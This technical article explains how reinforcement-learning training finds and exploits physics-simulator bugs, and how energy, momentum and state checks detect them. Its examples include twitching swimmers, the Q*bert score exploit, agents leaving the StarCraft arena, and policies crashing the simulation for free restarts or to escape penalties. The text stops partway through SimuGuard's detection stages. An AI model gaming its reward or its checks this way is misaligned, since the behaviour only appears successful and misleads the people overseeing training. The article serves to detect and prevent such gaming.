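# Detecting and patching simulator exploits during reinforcement-learning training

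## What is a simulator exploit and how does training find one?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts it to increase that reward. For robots, the environment is usually a physics simulator, because trials on a real machine take time, need experts to run them and wear out the equipment, as Muratore, Gienger and Peters point out in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). For video games, it is the game's own engine. Both are programs written by people, and they contain errors, such as energy appearing from nowhere or a wall letting a body through. Most of these errors do little harm until the agent can earn reward by using one. Training then tends to find it, and the agent ends up scoring well with motions that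 no real robot could make. Muratore and colleagues add that such behaviour can damage the robot that later carries it out.

### The training loop and the simulator step

The policy is the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. In most current work it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters, written θ. Training repeats one cycle. The policy runs in the simulator from a start state to an end, and the record of that run is a rollout. The rewards along the way add up to the return,

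R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T,

though many algorithms count later rewards a little less. After a batch of rollouts the algorithm changes θ so that behaviour like that of the high-return rollouts becomes more likely, and the cycle starts again. Gradient-based methods do this by raising the probability of actions that preceded a better return than usual. Evolutionary methods make many altered copies of a policy and keep the best. In either case the return decides which rollouts the algorithm favours. A return that comes from walking and an equal return that comes from a fault in the simulated floor push the parameters equally hard.

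A simulator advances in time steps, which commonly last a few milliseconds of simulated time. In each step, it computes the forces on every body (gravity, motors, springs) and the resulting accelerations. A contact solver computes the forces between touching bodies and pushes overlapping ones apart. An integrator then computes the next positions and velocities from the current ones. The order of these operations varies between engines. The robotics engine DART updates the velocities, corrects them for contacts, and then moves the bodies, according to its *Numerical Methods Primer*. MuJoCo, an engine popular in reinforcement-learning research, handles contacts together with the other forces and integrates last. Its manual page, *Simulation*, also describes checks in every step that reset the simulation when a value has become invalid or too large. These checks don't detect an error that gives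 a robot a little extra speed at each step, because the values still look ordinary.

### Where false physics enters

The integrator replaces continuous motion by short jumps. In the plainest scheme, the explicit Euler method, each jump uses the velocity and acceleration from the start of the step. Take a frictionless weight on a spring that swings f times a second, write ω = 2πf, and let h be the time step. In reality the weight's energy stays constant. Under explicit Euler every step multiplies it by

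1 + h²ω².

With a step of one millisecond and one swing a second, the weight gains about 4 per cent of energy per simulated second, which a little friction would hide. At ten swings a second its energy grows about 51-fold in the same time. Slow bodies therefore get nearly correct physics, and a body that shakes gets free energy. (The variant that DART uses, in which the new velocity moves the position, keeps the energy of such a weight within bounds as long as the step is short.)

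Contacts are harder, because the exact equations for touching bodies with friction are slow to solve and numerically fragile, so engines solve an easier problem instead. *CLASH* (2026), a paper on simulated collisions, names two common shortcuts. One simplifies the friction law, which may make friction point in the wrong direction. The other treats hard surfaces as slightly springy, which lets bodies sink into each other. The survey *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) describes the shortcuts specific to each engine. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) mentions that objects in MuJoCo can glide along with a gap between them, and that the Bullet engine's solver may stop at a fixed number of iterations before reaching an answer.

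When an engine detects an overlap, it has to push the objects apart, and the push can be violent. MuJoCo spreads the correction over several steps, while PhysX, a common alternative, makes it in one unless the user limits the speed. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a can that went from 0.2 to 22 metres per second in a single step because PhysX had falsely detected an overlap. Robots can also use real overlaps to move. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand anecdotes, describes a soft-robot simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that small bodies are more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps, and the corrective force shook the robots quickly across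 the floor.

Training can also exploit errors in a simulator's arithmetic. Computers store numbers in a fixed amount of memory, and a value too large for it can roll over to zero. In 1997, Robert Feldt used an evolutionary search to design control software for the cable that stops an aircraft on a carrier deck, and the search quickly found near-perfect solutions. According to Lehman and colleagues, these programs produced a force so large that its stored value rolled over to zero, which the simulation scored as a landing without stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

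A world may also lack a boundary that its designers assumed was there. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents in training to command small armies in the strategy game StarCraft II. The agents left the area in which the training software controlled their units. The game's built-in player then took over and fought fairly well, and the return went up. In other cases, the engine has a faulty rule. In NERO, a game whose robots evolve during play, a little-known bug in the Torque engine let robots with a certain wiggle walk up vertical walls.

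### Why a rare error comes to dominate

A flaw like these may show up in only one rollout out of thousands. It doesn't stay rare, partly because choosing the policy with the highest score favors errors that raise scores, even when the simulator's errors average to zero. Suppose two policies both have a true return of 10, and the simulator adds or subtracts 2 for each with equal chance. At least one of them scores 12 three times in four, so the higher of the two scores averages 11. With ten such policies, the highest score averages 11.996, although each policy's own score still averages 10.

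Muratore and colleagues call this the simulation optimization bias. Let J(θ, ξ) be the expected return of a policy in a simulator with physical parameters ξ, such as masses and friction coefficients, and let Ĵₙ(θ) be its average over n simulators drawn at random. Then

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ, ξ)] ≥ 0,

where both maxima run over all policies θ. The first term is what the winning policy appears to be worth, and the second is what the best policy is worth in truth. The proof rests on Jensen's inequality, which here says that the average of a maximum is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. The expected overestimate cannot grow, and in general shrinks, as n rises, which is one argument for training in many randomized simulators at once. But the theorem covers the gentle case, in which errors differ from one simulator to the next and so average out. A bug in the integrator sits in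 all n copies.

Repeated selection can spread an exploit through a population of policies. If one policy out of 300 finds a bug that doubles its score, and each policy leaves copies in proportion to its score, the ratio of exploiting to ordinary policies starts at 1 to 299 and doubles every generation. The exploiters are the majority after nine generations. Real algorithms add noise and mutation, and a fragile exploit can get lost in its first few generations, but one that survives them has a large advantage.

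### The definition and its borders

A simulator exploit is behaviour that earns reward only because the simulator departs from the physics or rules it should represent. One can test for this by correcting the simulator, leaving the reward function unchanged, and checking whether the behaviour still earns the reward. The false contact that launched the can was a simulator error but not an exploit, because it turned a successful placement into a failure, and training does not reinforce behaviour that lowers the score.

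The best-known case of an agent gaming its task falls outside this definition. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, despite catching fire, ramming other boats and going the wrong way. The game worked as its makers built it, and the mistake was using its score as a reward for racing, so no correction to the simulated water or boats would have fixed the problem. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title term for any behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, which covers both the CoastRunners case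 and the use of simulator bugs. The narrower term is more useful for repair because it locates the fault in the simulator.

Errors in a learned world model also need separate treatment. Such a model is a neural network that replaces the hand-written simulator and is trained on recorded data to predict the next state. Dharna and colleagues recount the case of an agent in a learned copy of the game Doom that moved in a way that extinguished the monsters' fireballs. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained walking policies inside such networks, and most of the policies failed in a conventional physics model. These failures closely resemble simulator exploits, but they come from bad predictions, typically in states far from the training data, and there is no faulty line of code to correct.

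Some solutions look like bugs but are physically sound. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm that could not turn directly towards distant targets because a programming mistake had disabled its main motor. Evolution found a controller that moved the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. The bug made the task harder, and the swing that overcame it is physically valid. Robots that move without using their feet can also be sound solutions.

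Some cases are hard to classify. Krakovna and colleagues concede that unexpected solutions lie on a spectrum, and that they have no objective way to separate the good from the bad. Dharna and colleagues classify a fault by how it was repaired. The StarCraft developers changed the boundary logic, so the fault counts as one in the environment. If they had added a penalty for leaving the area, it would have counted as a fault in the reward. This criterion is weak because it makes the classification of the agents' behaviour depend on a later choice by the developers. The test above works better here, since closing the gap in the software removes the return without changing the reward. It works less well for the hide-and-seek agents that fled forever across an unbounded floor. An endless plane breaks no law of physics, and whether it departs from the rules depends on what playground the designers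 intended.

### Sims's creatures and the Q\*bert agent

In 1994 the computer-graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that set the torque at each joint. A genetic algorithm altered bodies and networks together. Populations typically numbered 300, the best fifth survived each generation, and fitter survivors had more offspring. Sims scored land creatures by their average speed over the ground, and early on they evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over, some somersaulting to go further. Falling over obeys physics, so the fault was in the task, not the simulator. Sims fixed it by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

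Sims scored the swimmers by how fast they travelled through simulated water. The simulator at first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion, according to Lehman and colleagues. Some creatures then evolved a rapid twitch of small body parts. Euler errors accumulate during fast motion, as with the weight on the spring, and the spurious energy drove these creatures along at unrealistic speeds. The jumpers, scored by the height they reached, exploited a bug in the collision code. When the corners of two of a creature's own body parts met in a certain way, an error in the code threw the whole creature into the air. In correct physics, the forces between two parts of one body cancel, so they cannot by themselves lift its centre of mass. After Sims patched both faults, creatures evolved that moved in physically valid ways. The published system uses an integrator that estimates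 its own error and adjusts the time step accordingly.

The Q\*bert agent did the equivalent in a game. In Q\*bert the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing each cube's colour by landing on it, and completes the level by changing them all. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained a network with about 1.7 million parameters on an Atari version of the game. Their algorithm, an evolution strategy, made 798 copies of the current parameters in each round, added random noise to each copy, let each play one rollout and ranked them by score. It then updated the parameters with a weighted average of the noise added to the best 50 copies. The weights depend only on rank, so a single lucky copy that ranks first supplies about 8 per cent of the update.

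The agent learned to complete the first level and then hop around, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the cubes began to blink and the agent rapidly gained points until the rollout reached its time limit, with a score close to a million. The best previous score was around 24,000, according to Lehman and colleagues. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over repeatedly. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why the game behaved this way. The exploit also did not always work. In 30 test rollouts of the same network from slightly different starts, 22 ended with a low score. The mean was still 263,242, compared with 16,673 and 5,137 for the policies from the other two training runs. An exploit that usually fails can still average far more points than normal play if it scores enough when it works.

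Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, told BBC News that the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right" and doubted that the arcade version would do the same (*AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*). The agent had played a port of the game. Its million points stand as a record on that port but don't measure skill at Q\*bert.

In a second strategy from the same experiments, the agent repeatedly lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the pyramid. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the agent loses a life each time but earns enough points for the kill to gain a new one, which would be poor play within the rules. Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, instead write that the game fails to count the lost life, which would make the strategy a simulator exploit.

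Sims wrote in 1994 that any bug that lets energy leak into the simulation, or even a round-off error, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Sims added that evolution can be a lazy and often amusing way to debug a physics program, though not necessarily the most practical one.

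## How does an energy check catch motion that physics forbids?

A physics simulator already computes the numbers needed to detect the energy leaks that Sims warned of. A robot's mechanical energy is the kinetic energy of its motion plus the potential energy stored by gravity and springs. Motors and outside pushes can raise the total, and friction and damping lower it. Nothing else should change it. If the total rises by 5 joules (J) while the motors deliver only 3, the simulator has created the other 2 from nothing.

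### The balance

The rule follows from Newton's second law. Take a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. A motor pulls on the mass with force F, and a damper resists its velocity v with force cv, so that

m dv/dt = F − kx − cv,

where x is the stretch of the spring. Multiplying by v and moving the spring term to the left gives

d/dt (½mv² + ½kx²) = Fv − cv².

The bracket holds the kinetic energy of the mass and the potential energy of the spring. Fv is the power that the motor delivers, and cv² is the power that the damper turns into heat. A robot with many joints obeys the same balance, with torques and joint velocities in place of F and v. Lutter, Listmann and Peters (2019), in *Deep Lagrangian Networks for end-to-end learning of energy-based control*, used it to train a neural network whose learned physics respects conservation of energy. A monitor can use it to test a simulator instead.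 For time step k, let

rₖ = (Eₖ₊₁ − Eₖ) − Wₖ + Dₖ.

Here E is the mechanical energy, W the work that motors and outside forces do during the step, and D the energy lost to damping and friction. The energy residual, r, is zero in exact physics. It is positive when energy appears without a source and negative when energy vanishes.

### A spring under two integrators

The energy that explicit Euler adds to a weight on a spring is a residual in this sense. With no motor and no damper, and with ω² = k/m, one step of length h gives

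v′ = v − hω²x and x′ = x + hv.

Substituting these into the energy formula cancels the terms in xv and leaves E′ = (1 + h²ω²)E. Nothing did any work, so the whole gain is residual.

A 1 kg mass on a spring with ω = 20 radians per second, stretched by 10 cm and released, starts with 2 J of energy. With a time step of h = 0.01 s, each step multiplies the energy by 1.04, so the first residual is 0.08 J. After 100 steps, or one second, the energy has grown about fifty-fold to 101 J. Halving the time step cuts the growth over the same second to about seven-fold. Limiting the gain to 1 per cent a second would require a time step of about 0.025 milliseconds.

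Most engines use the same variant as DART, called semi-implicit Euler, in which x′ = x + hv′. MuJoCo's *Computation*, the manual chapter on the engine's mathematics, calls this version strictly better and gives that as the reason for not offering the explicit one. For the spring, the quantity

½(v² + ω²x² − hω²xv)

now stays exactly constant. It differs from the true energy by at most a fraction hω/2, here a tenth, so the energy swings between about 1.8 and 2.2 J however long the simulation runs.

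The semi-implicit method's individual residuals range from about −0.08 to +0.08 J, hardly smaller than the explicit method's, whose first step also gave 0.08 J. But the semi-implicit errors cancel over each swing, while the explicit errors add up. An alarm that checks one step at a time can therefore confuse a harmless integrator with one whose errors accumulate.

The bound also depends on the system. MuJoCo includes a complicated pendulum model that soon diverges under the engine's semi-implicit method, conserves energy well under a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method (which evaluates the forces four times per step), and loses energy under a third integrator. Fast-spinning bodies of uneven shape can also gain energy if the integrator treats their gyroscopic forces explicitly. A policy that found such a spin would gain energy much as Sims's twitching swimmers did.

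### Keeping the accounts

MuJoCo can report kinetic and potential energy at every step, but the option is off by default. MuJoCo's *XML Reference* describes the extra computing time as usually negligible and recommends energy monitoring as one of the best accuracy checks for a system that should conserve energy. For engines that don't report energy, Pinocchio, a software library for robot dynamics, can compute it from a robot model. The check also has to separate the forces already accounted for in E from the rest. This is easier in MuJoCo 3.0.1 and later, which list spring, damper, gravity-compensation and fluid forces separately, according to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2025).

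| Quantity in MuJoCo | Place in the balance |
|---|---|
| Kinetic and potential energy | E, which includes gravity and passive springs |
| Motor forces | W |
| Forces that the user applies to joints or bodies | W |
| Gravity compensation | W, because E still counts the body's full weight |
| Damper and fluid forces | D |
| Spring forces | Left out, because E already contains them |
| Contact and joint-limit forces | An account of their own |

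The monitor needs to track work done by contact forces separately, because including it in W would defeat the check. Zhou and colleagues, whose own detector compares speeds rather than work, report that the can PhysX threw out of its basket gained 2.4 J in one step while no part of the robot touched it. A contact force delivered that energy, so including its work in W would make the residual zero and the launch would look legitimate. Excluding it leaves a residual of 2.4 J, which exposes the error. Real contacts do exchange energy with bodies, but a floor at rest can only return energy it has absorbed, so the running total of contact work should never rise above zero.

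Dampers need a similar test. MuJoCo lets users describe damping by a polynomial in the velocity, and badly chosen coefficients make the "damper" push a joint in the direction it is already moving. The engine doesn't check for this. A monitor that takes D from the engine's damper forces would record a negative loss that exactly cancels the energy gain, so it also has to check that D never falls below zero.

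The check should add up the motors' work over every simulator step, because a policy usually acts less often than the simulator steps. Suppose a motor pushes a 1 kg block from rest with 10 newtons for 40 ms, or ten steps of 4 ms. The block ends with 0.08 J of kinetic energy. A monitor that multiplies the force by the velocity at the start of the action calculates zero work, so it wrongly reports 0.08 J of unexplained energy. Summing over the ten steps with each step's starting velocity gives 0.072 J, and using the average of each step's starting and final velocities gives the full 0.08 J. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, also recommend averaging the power at the start and end of each step. The error per step then shrinks with the cube of the step length instead of the square.

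An energy check can also go wrong because MuJoCo computes the energy before it integrates. After a step, the reported energy is still that of the old state, while the positions and velocities are new. Code that pairs them compares each change in energy with the work of the wrong step. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found a similar but harmless mismatch in Reacher, a widely used arm-reaching task, where observations combine updated joint angles with a fingertip position from earlier in the step. The mismatch was only about 6 parts in a billion, and one extra call to refresh the positions removed it.

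It makes sense to test the energy check on a simple case first. The model file *energy conserving pendulum* describes a chain of four bodies and a spring. It turns on energy reporting and turns off contacts and other constraints. The model also has no motor, so any change in the reported total energy is integration error.

### Where to set the alarms

No simulator has a residual of exactly zero, so the limit has to be set from rollouts known to be sound, such as those from a hand-written controller or a policy that has already worked on a real robot. These rollouts should include motions as fast as the new policy's, because the error grows with speed.

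Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that agents learn to swing up, shows how high this floor can be. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael measured the energy drift of a fault-free version at several time steps. At 0.2 s, the default in the Gymnasium library, the relative drift was 0.36 per cent, enough to hide a 30 per cent error in the mass or length of a link. At 0.05 s the drift fell to about 4 parts in a million, and the same test could detect errors of 0.1 per cent. If fault-free motion already produces large residuals, shortening the time step helps more than refining the threshold.

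Calibrating the limit on whole rollouts works better than calibrating it on single steps. A 20-second rollout at 4 ms has 5,000 steps, so a limit that sound motion exceeds once in a thousand steps gives five false alarms per rollout on average. The alternative is to record the largest residual in each sound rollout and set the limit so that, say, one rollout in a hundred exceeds it. Successive steps also resemble each other, so they carry less information than the same number of independent steps. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's test raised too many false alarms on Acrobot when they treated blocks of one trajectory as independent, but kept to its intended rate when they compared whole trajectories.

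No per-step limit on energy gain is enough by itself, because gains below the limit can add up. Suppose the limit is 0.1 J and each step lasts 4 ms. A policy that gains just under 0.1 J in every step never triggers the alarm, yet it gains nearly 25 J each second, enough to lift a 10 kg robot by about 25 cm. Training can even select for these small gains. If the monitor discards every rollout that triggers the alarm, only exploits that stay below the limit can be reinforced.

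The remedy is a second alarm on the accumulated residual. A plain total over the rollout has a weakness, because energy that vanishes in one place can hide energy gained in another. A common device in quality control avoids most of this:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + rₖ − a).

The allowance a covers the energy drift of valid motion, and the sum restarts whenever it would fall below zero, so earlier losses can't offset later gains. With a = 0.01 J and an alarm at 2 J, a leak of 0.09 J per step triggers the alarm after 25 steps, or a tenth of a second. The semi-implicit spring never triggers it because its energy swings by only 0.4 J. A leak smaller than the allowance still goes undetected, but at 250 steps a second it yields at most 2.5 J per second instead of 25. The per-step alarm remains useful because it identifies the moment of a sudden launch, which is where the search for the bug should begin.

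Both alarms work better when the check computes a separate energy balance for each body, because a gain of 2.4 J is very large for a 10-gram can but may be smaller than the rounding error in a heavy arm's energy.

### Momentum

An energy check misses some impossible motions because their energy balances. Suppose a robot's motor pushes a foot down but the simulator leaves out the opposite push on the trunk. The robot accelerates without touching anything. The check includes the motor's work, which equals the energy gained, so the residual is zero.

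A momentum check catches this case. Total momentum p, the sum of mass times velocity over all bodies, changes only through forces from outside the robot:

pₖ₊₁ − pₖ = h(mg + F),

where m is the robot's total mass, g the acceleration of gravity and F the sum of ground contacts and other outside forces. Forces between the robot's own parts cancel. While the robot is in the air with nothing pushing on it, F is zero and its centre of mass has to follow a parabola, whatever the limbs do. One can test that from recorded positions alone. If a 12 kg robot received an unmatched force of 6 newtons for half a second, its velocity would be off by 0.25 metres per second.

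MuJoCo had a fault of this kind until version 3.1.0, released in December 2023. It affected actuators that apply a force in the frame of another movable part, such as a motor command for a quadruped's foot expressed relative to its trunk. According to MuJoCo's list of bug fixes, these actuators could violate conservation of momentum. The entry includes no example of a policy exploiting the bug, but a quadruped learning to run or jump could have earned more reward by doing so.

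Angular momentum about the centre of mass must also stay constant in flight. The check has to use angular momentum rather than orientation, because a body can turn in the air without breaking this rule. A falling cat, for example, turns over with no angular momentum by moving its front and back halves in sequence. MuJoCo has a sensor for angular momentum.

The energy and momentum checks can't replace each other. When a false contact with the floor throws a robot upwards, the engine reports a matching floor force, so the momentum check passes. The energy check fails because a floor at rest has done positive work. Sims's jumpers, which were thrown into the air by a collision between two of their own parts, would have failed both checks.

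### How engineers use the same balance

Engineers who simulate crashes and structural loads have long tracked energy in this way. Abaqus, a program for such simulations, adds up kinetic energy, internal energy, heat and the losses to viscosity and friction, then subtracts the work done by outside loads and the heat that flows in. According to the manual page *Statement of energy balance*, the result should stay constant, and in practice the error is generally below 1 per cent.

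The page also lists, as a separate term, the work done by contact penalties, the artificial forces that push overlapping surfaces apart. The can requires the same separation because the total may balance even when a single term reveals the fault. Another term, artificial strain energy, contains energy held by forces that exist only to stabilize the calculation. A large value means the engineer should refine the mesh.

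The 1 per cent figure does not suit reinforcement learning. It is too strict for the semi-implicit spring, which would fail because of a harmless 10 per cent swing in energy. It is also too lax for a robot whose motors deliver 200 watts for 20 seconds. They do 4,000 J of work, and 1 per cent of that is 40 J, enough to throw a 20 kg robot 20 cm into the air. In a crash simulation, an error of that size is usually spread over the run and benefits nobody, but a policy trained to jump can exploit it to great effect by gaining all 40 J at take-off.

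### False alarms

Damping can make an energy check report free energy where there is none. For stability, MuJoCo's default integrator in effect applies joint damping at the new, lower velocity. Suppose a 1 kg mass moves at 1 m/s against a damper with c = 20 N·s/m, and the time step is 0.01 s. After one step, the mass has slowed to 0.83 m/s and lost 0.153 J. A monitor that uses the old velocity calculates a loss of 0.2 J and reports the 0.047 J difference as free energy. To get the right loss, the monitor can multiply the force the integrator applied by the average velocity over the step and by the time step.

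Contacts are the largest source of false alarms. MuJoCo's contacts are soft and behave somewhat like springs, but according to MuJoCo's documentation, the reported energy leaves out whatever they store. A 1 kg ball dropped from half a metre lands with 4.9 J of kinetic energy. This energy disappears from the report while the contact compresses, and part of it returns within a few steps on the rebound, which looks like a burst of free energy. The check can avoid this false alarm by comparing the energy at first touch with the energy at separation. A ball that leaves with 3 J has lost 1.9 J, and only a ball that leaves with more than 4.9 J is suspicious. This works less well for a standing robot, whose feet may stay on the ground for the entire rollout, so the check has to use the running total of contact work instead.

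Other alarms come from unrecorded forces. Training code may push a robot by overwriting its velocity, which changes its energy without any force appearing in the log. In the kitchen benchmark RoboCasa, Zhou and colleagues found code that sets the position of a door joint between steps. Objects that the user moves directly can also do work on whatever they hit. Engines also account for energy differently. The physics engine AGX reports energy changes for each body but counts all external forces as dissipation, according to Algoryx's *energy calculations*. A user who also enters those forces as work counts them twice.

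### Faults that leave the energy in balance

An energy check can reveal errors that other measures of quality miss. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) tested neural networks trained to imitate a projectile, a pendulum and a mass on a spring, and found that they could predict motion fairly well and still break conservation of energy. In trajectories from one type of network, the energy varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the true ones. Reward curves can also miss errors in the physics. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave Acrobot agents a bonus based on an energy formula with masses up to twice their proper value, and the agents learned about as fast as with the correct formula.

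The same authors planted fifteen faults in copies of Acrobot and Reacher, including wrong masses, missing terms in the equations and swapped observations. They compared energy and several geometric relations with those of a healthy simulator. Without measurement noise, the test found all fifteen faults and raised no alarm on the two healthy controls. That result depends on taking the energy formula from the specification. If the monitor instead uses the simulator's own energy report, a wrong mass, such as a 1.3 kg link where the design has 1.0 kg, appears on both sides of the balance and cancels. The method also does not cover walking and running with many contacts, where robots find many of their exploits.

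An energy check misses a body that glides through a wall at constant speed, because the body keeps both its energy and its momentum. It can also miss wrong friction. A foot that grips without slipping does no work against the floor, so a simulator that lets a robot sprint on ice as if on rubber produces no residual. A motor stronger than any real one also passes, because the check only tests whether the motor's work is accounted for. The check can't be used in a game such as Q\*bert, which has no energy to balance.

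False dissipation leaves a negative residual and is harder to handle. A robot that has to land from a great height or stop a fast swing benefits when the simulator destroys energy. An alarm on negative residuals would catch this during free motion, but it is of little use during contact, because every real landing also loses energy and the reported total doesn't show how much of the loss a real leg and floor would have absorbed.

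## How are false contacts and other impossible events detected?

An energy check misses a body that glides through a wall at constant speed, but checks on the simulator's state can catch it because the body is in an impossible position for a few time steps. State checks compare positions, speeds, joint angles and contacts with known limits, and most need only a few lines of code. False contacts are harder to catch because they may last a single time step. Zhou and colleagues built SimuGuard to detect them and used it to trace one kind of false contact to a single constant in a physics engine.

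### Limits on the state

The simplest check looks for invalid numbers. An undefined operation such as 0/0 produces NaN ("not a number"), and a result too large to store becomes infinity. Most such values spread silently through a training program. According to *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a page in the manual of the reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, plain Python stops only for a division by zero, and the numerical library NumPy prints a warning and continues. Comparing NaN with a limit always gives false, so an alarm that goes off when the speed is above 10 misses NaN, while one that goes off unless the speed is at most 10 catches it.

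Many standard tasks already end a rollout when the simulation leaves set limits. MuJoCo's two-legged Walker2d does so when a value is no longer finite or when the robot's height or tilt goes out of range. Humanoid checks only the height, according to *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023). *SafeExplorer* (2026) sets the range for the torso of its four-legged Ant at 0.3 to 1.5 metres, and notes that the standard Half-Cheetah never ends a rollout early. These termination conditions mainly save computing time on robots that have fallen. A contact error that throws an upright robot forward at 20 m/s, one metre above the ground, may not trigger any of them.

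Physics gives tighter limits. A body that starts at rest and falls a height H reaches a speed of at most √(2gH), which is 4.4 m/s for a one-metre fall. A force F can change the velocity of a mass m by at most hF/m in a time step h. If a gripper can push with 50 newtons, it can add 0.4 m/s to a 0.5 kg object in a 4 ms step, and gravity adds 0.04 m/s. Legitimate collisions can exceed this limit on velocity change. For example, a ball that lands at 3 m/s and rebounds at 2 m/s changes its velocity by 5 m/s within a few milliseconds. Limits on acceleration therefore work best for bodies in free flight.

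Limits on joint angles should come from the robot's specification, with a small margin because MuJoCo's joint limits are soft and give a little under load. Limits stored in the training software can be wrong. Until version 1.3.0 (April 2026), mjlab, a robot-training framework built on MuJoCo, gave joints without limits a range from zero to zero, so a check that read those values would have flagged every turn of a wheel. Position limits are simpler, and a test against the arena boundary would have caught the StarCraft units as soon as they left the area under the agents' control.

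A check for bodies passing through walls should test for overlap at each step and also test whether the line between a body's positions at consecutive steps crosses the wall. At 22 m/s a body moves 8.8 cm in a 4 ms step, so a small object can be in front of a 5 cm wall at one step and behind it at the next, and an overlap test alone would miss the crossing.

Slower bodies do overlap, and deep overlap is a useful warning sign, though what counts as too deep depends on how soft the user has made the contacts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of work on robot hands, finds that researchers measure overlap on the reference motions a policy should imitate but not on the policy's own rollouts, so they miss the motions that training selected. *Midas* (2022) shows why those motions matter. Its developers trained policies to put a peg into a hole, once in the Bullet engine and once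 in a simulator that prevents all overlap. After 30 training iterations, many of the successful Bullet rollouts ended with the peg visibly inside the material of its container. The success check evidently allowed this overlap, though the developers did not test whether the successes would disappear without it.

State checks are less useful in learned simulators, which may never produce the states that the checks look for. Singh's networks were trained on 10,000 rows of data that contained no falls. In most of these networks, at most one of 512 simulated rollouts ended in a fall, so a height limit would have flagged almost none of them. Yet the policies trained in these networks fell in all 80 rollouts in a conventional physics engine. Distance from the training data was a better sign of failure. The failed policies' simulated states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the data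 than those of a policy that the original developers had trained.

### When the simulator restarts itself

MuJoCo checks positions and velocities at the start of every step, and accelerations just before it integrates. If a value is invalid or too large, the engine resets the simulation. This returns the robot to the reference pose in its model, which is typically upright for a walking robot, and sets its velocities, controls and the clock to zero. The engine issues a warning, but the program keeps running. If the training code doesn't handle the reset, it keeps adding rewards to the same rollout.

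This can let the agent restart without ending the rollout. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step while it stands, a fall ends the rollout, and the policy always falls after 40 steps, for a return of 40. If the policy finds a violent motion that makes the numbers overflow just before the robot hits the ground, the robot is upright again and can earn another 40 points. By repeating this, it can fill a rollout of 1,000 steps and collect about 1,000 points without learning to balance. If the reward is for forward speed, a robot could collect it by repeatedly falling forwards.

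The usual termination conditions usually miss invalid accelerations and positions because they check the state after the simulator has reset. An invalid acceleration triggers the reset within the same step. An invalid position at the end of a step remains until the next step begins, but each policy action usually spans several steps, so the training code rarely reads the state before the reset.

MuJoCo separately counts invalid values in positions, velocities, accelerations and controls, as MuJoCo's *Types* shows, but every reset clears the counts. Comparing simulated time before and after each action is simpler, because a lower time afterwards means the engine has restarted. Since version 3.2.1 (August 2024), MuJoCo has also let users turn off automatic resets so that the training code can handle invalid values itself.

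Once the code detects an impossible event, it can end the rollout. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), a system that trains simulated animals to imitate recorded movement, ends a rollout when the state contains NaN. For its freely moving animals, it also ends a rollout when the body strays too far from the recording in position, orientation or joint angles, which catches many impossible motions that don't produce NaN.

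Ending the rollout removes the free restart but can give the policy a reason to crash the simulation. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, a policy that is 200 steps away avoids losing 200 points by crashing. The code should therefore discard such a rollout or subtract the penalty for the steps it skipped. mjlab's *FAQ & Troubleshooting* warns that ending rollouts can also prevent learning. If invalid numbers appear exactly when the robot tries to grasp an object, and each attempt ends the rollout, the policy never learns to grasp. The page calls this kind of termination a "band-aid solution" and recommends finding the cause. The tool described in mjlab's *NaN Guard* helps with this by saving the simulation states around the failure and letting the user step through them in a viewer.

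Training frameworks can hide the end of a rollout. By default, mjlab resets a finished simulation and returns the first observation of the next rollout. A monitor that reads the state at that point misses the last step, where the fault may have occurred. mjlab 1.3.0 added a setting that returns the true final state instead.

### What SimuGuard records and flags

SimuGuard looks for contact artifacts, which are motions that start at a contact and that neither the robot's push nor gravity accounts for. A check for invalid numbers would miss a can that leaves its basket at 22 m/s, because all its values are valid. A limit on top speed would catch that can but would miss slower ejections and flag many ordinary falls.

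The monitor attaches to the physics step of an existing benchmark. Before each step, it records the motor commands, the applied forces and any change that the benchmark's own code makes to the state between steps. After each step, it records the position, orientation and velocity of every body, along with the impulse (force times duration) and depth of overlap for each touching pair. It records every step because an ejection happens within a single step, between two camera frames. Recording did not disturb the simulation, as all 59 tracked trajectories were identical with the monitor on and off.

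Detection has three stages.

1. **Sudden motion after a contact.** An object becomes a candidate if it touched something within the last 40 ms, moves faster than 0.5 m/s and changed its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one 4 ms step. That is about nine times the acceleration of gravity. Within 240 ms the object must also travel at least 4 cm and either fly free for 16 ms or stay in violent contact with its container.
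2. **Gravity.** SimuGuard takes the object's peak speed in the 0.1 s after the event and divides it by √(2gΔz), the speed that a fall through the height Δz would give, where Δz is how far the object had dropped before the peak. It keeps the event only if the ratio exceeds 1.5.
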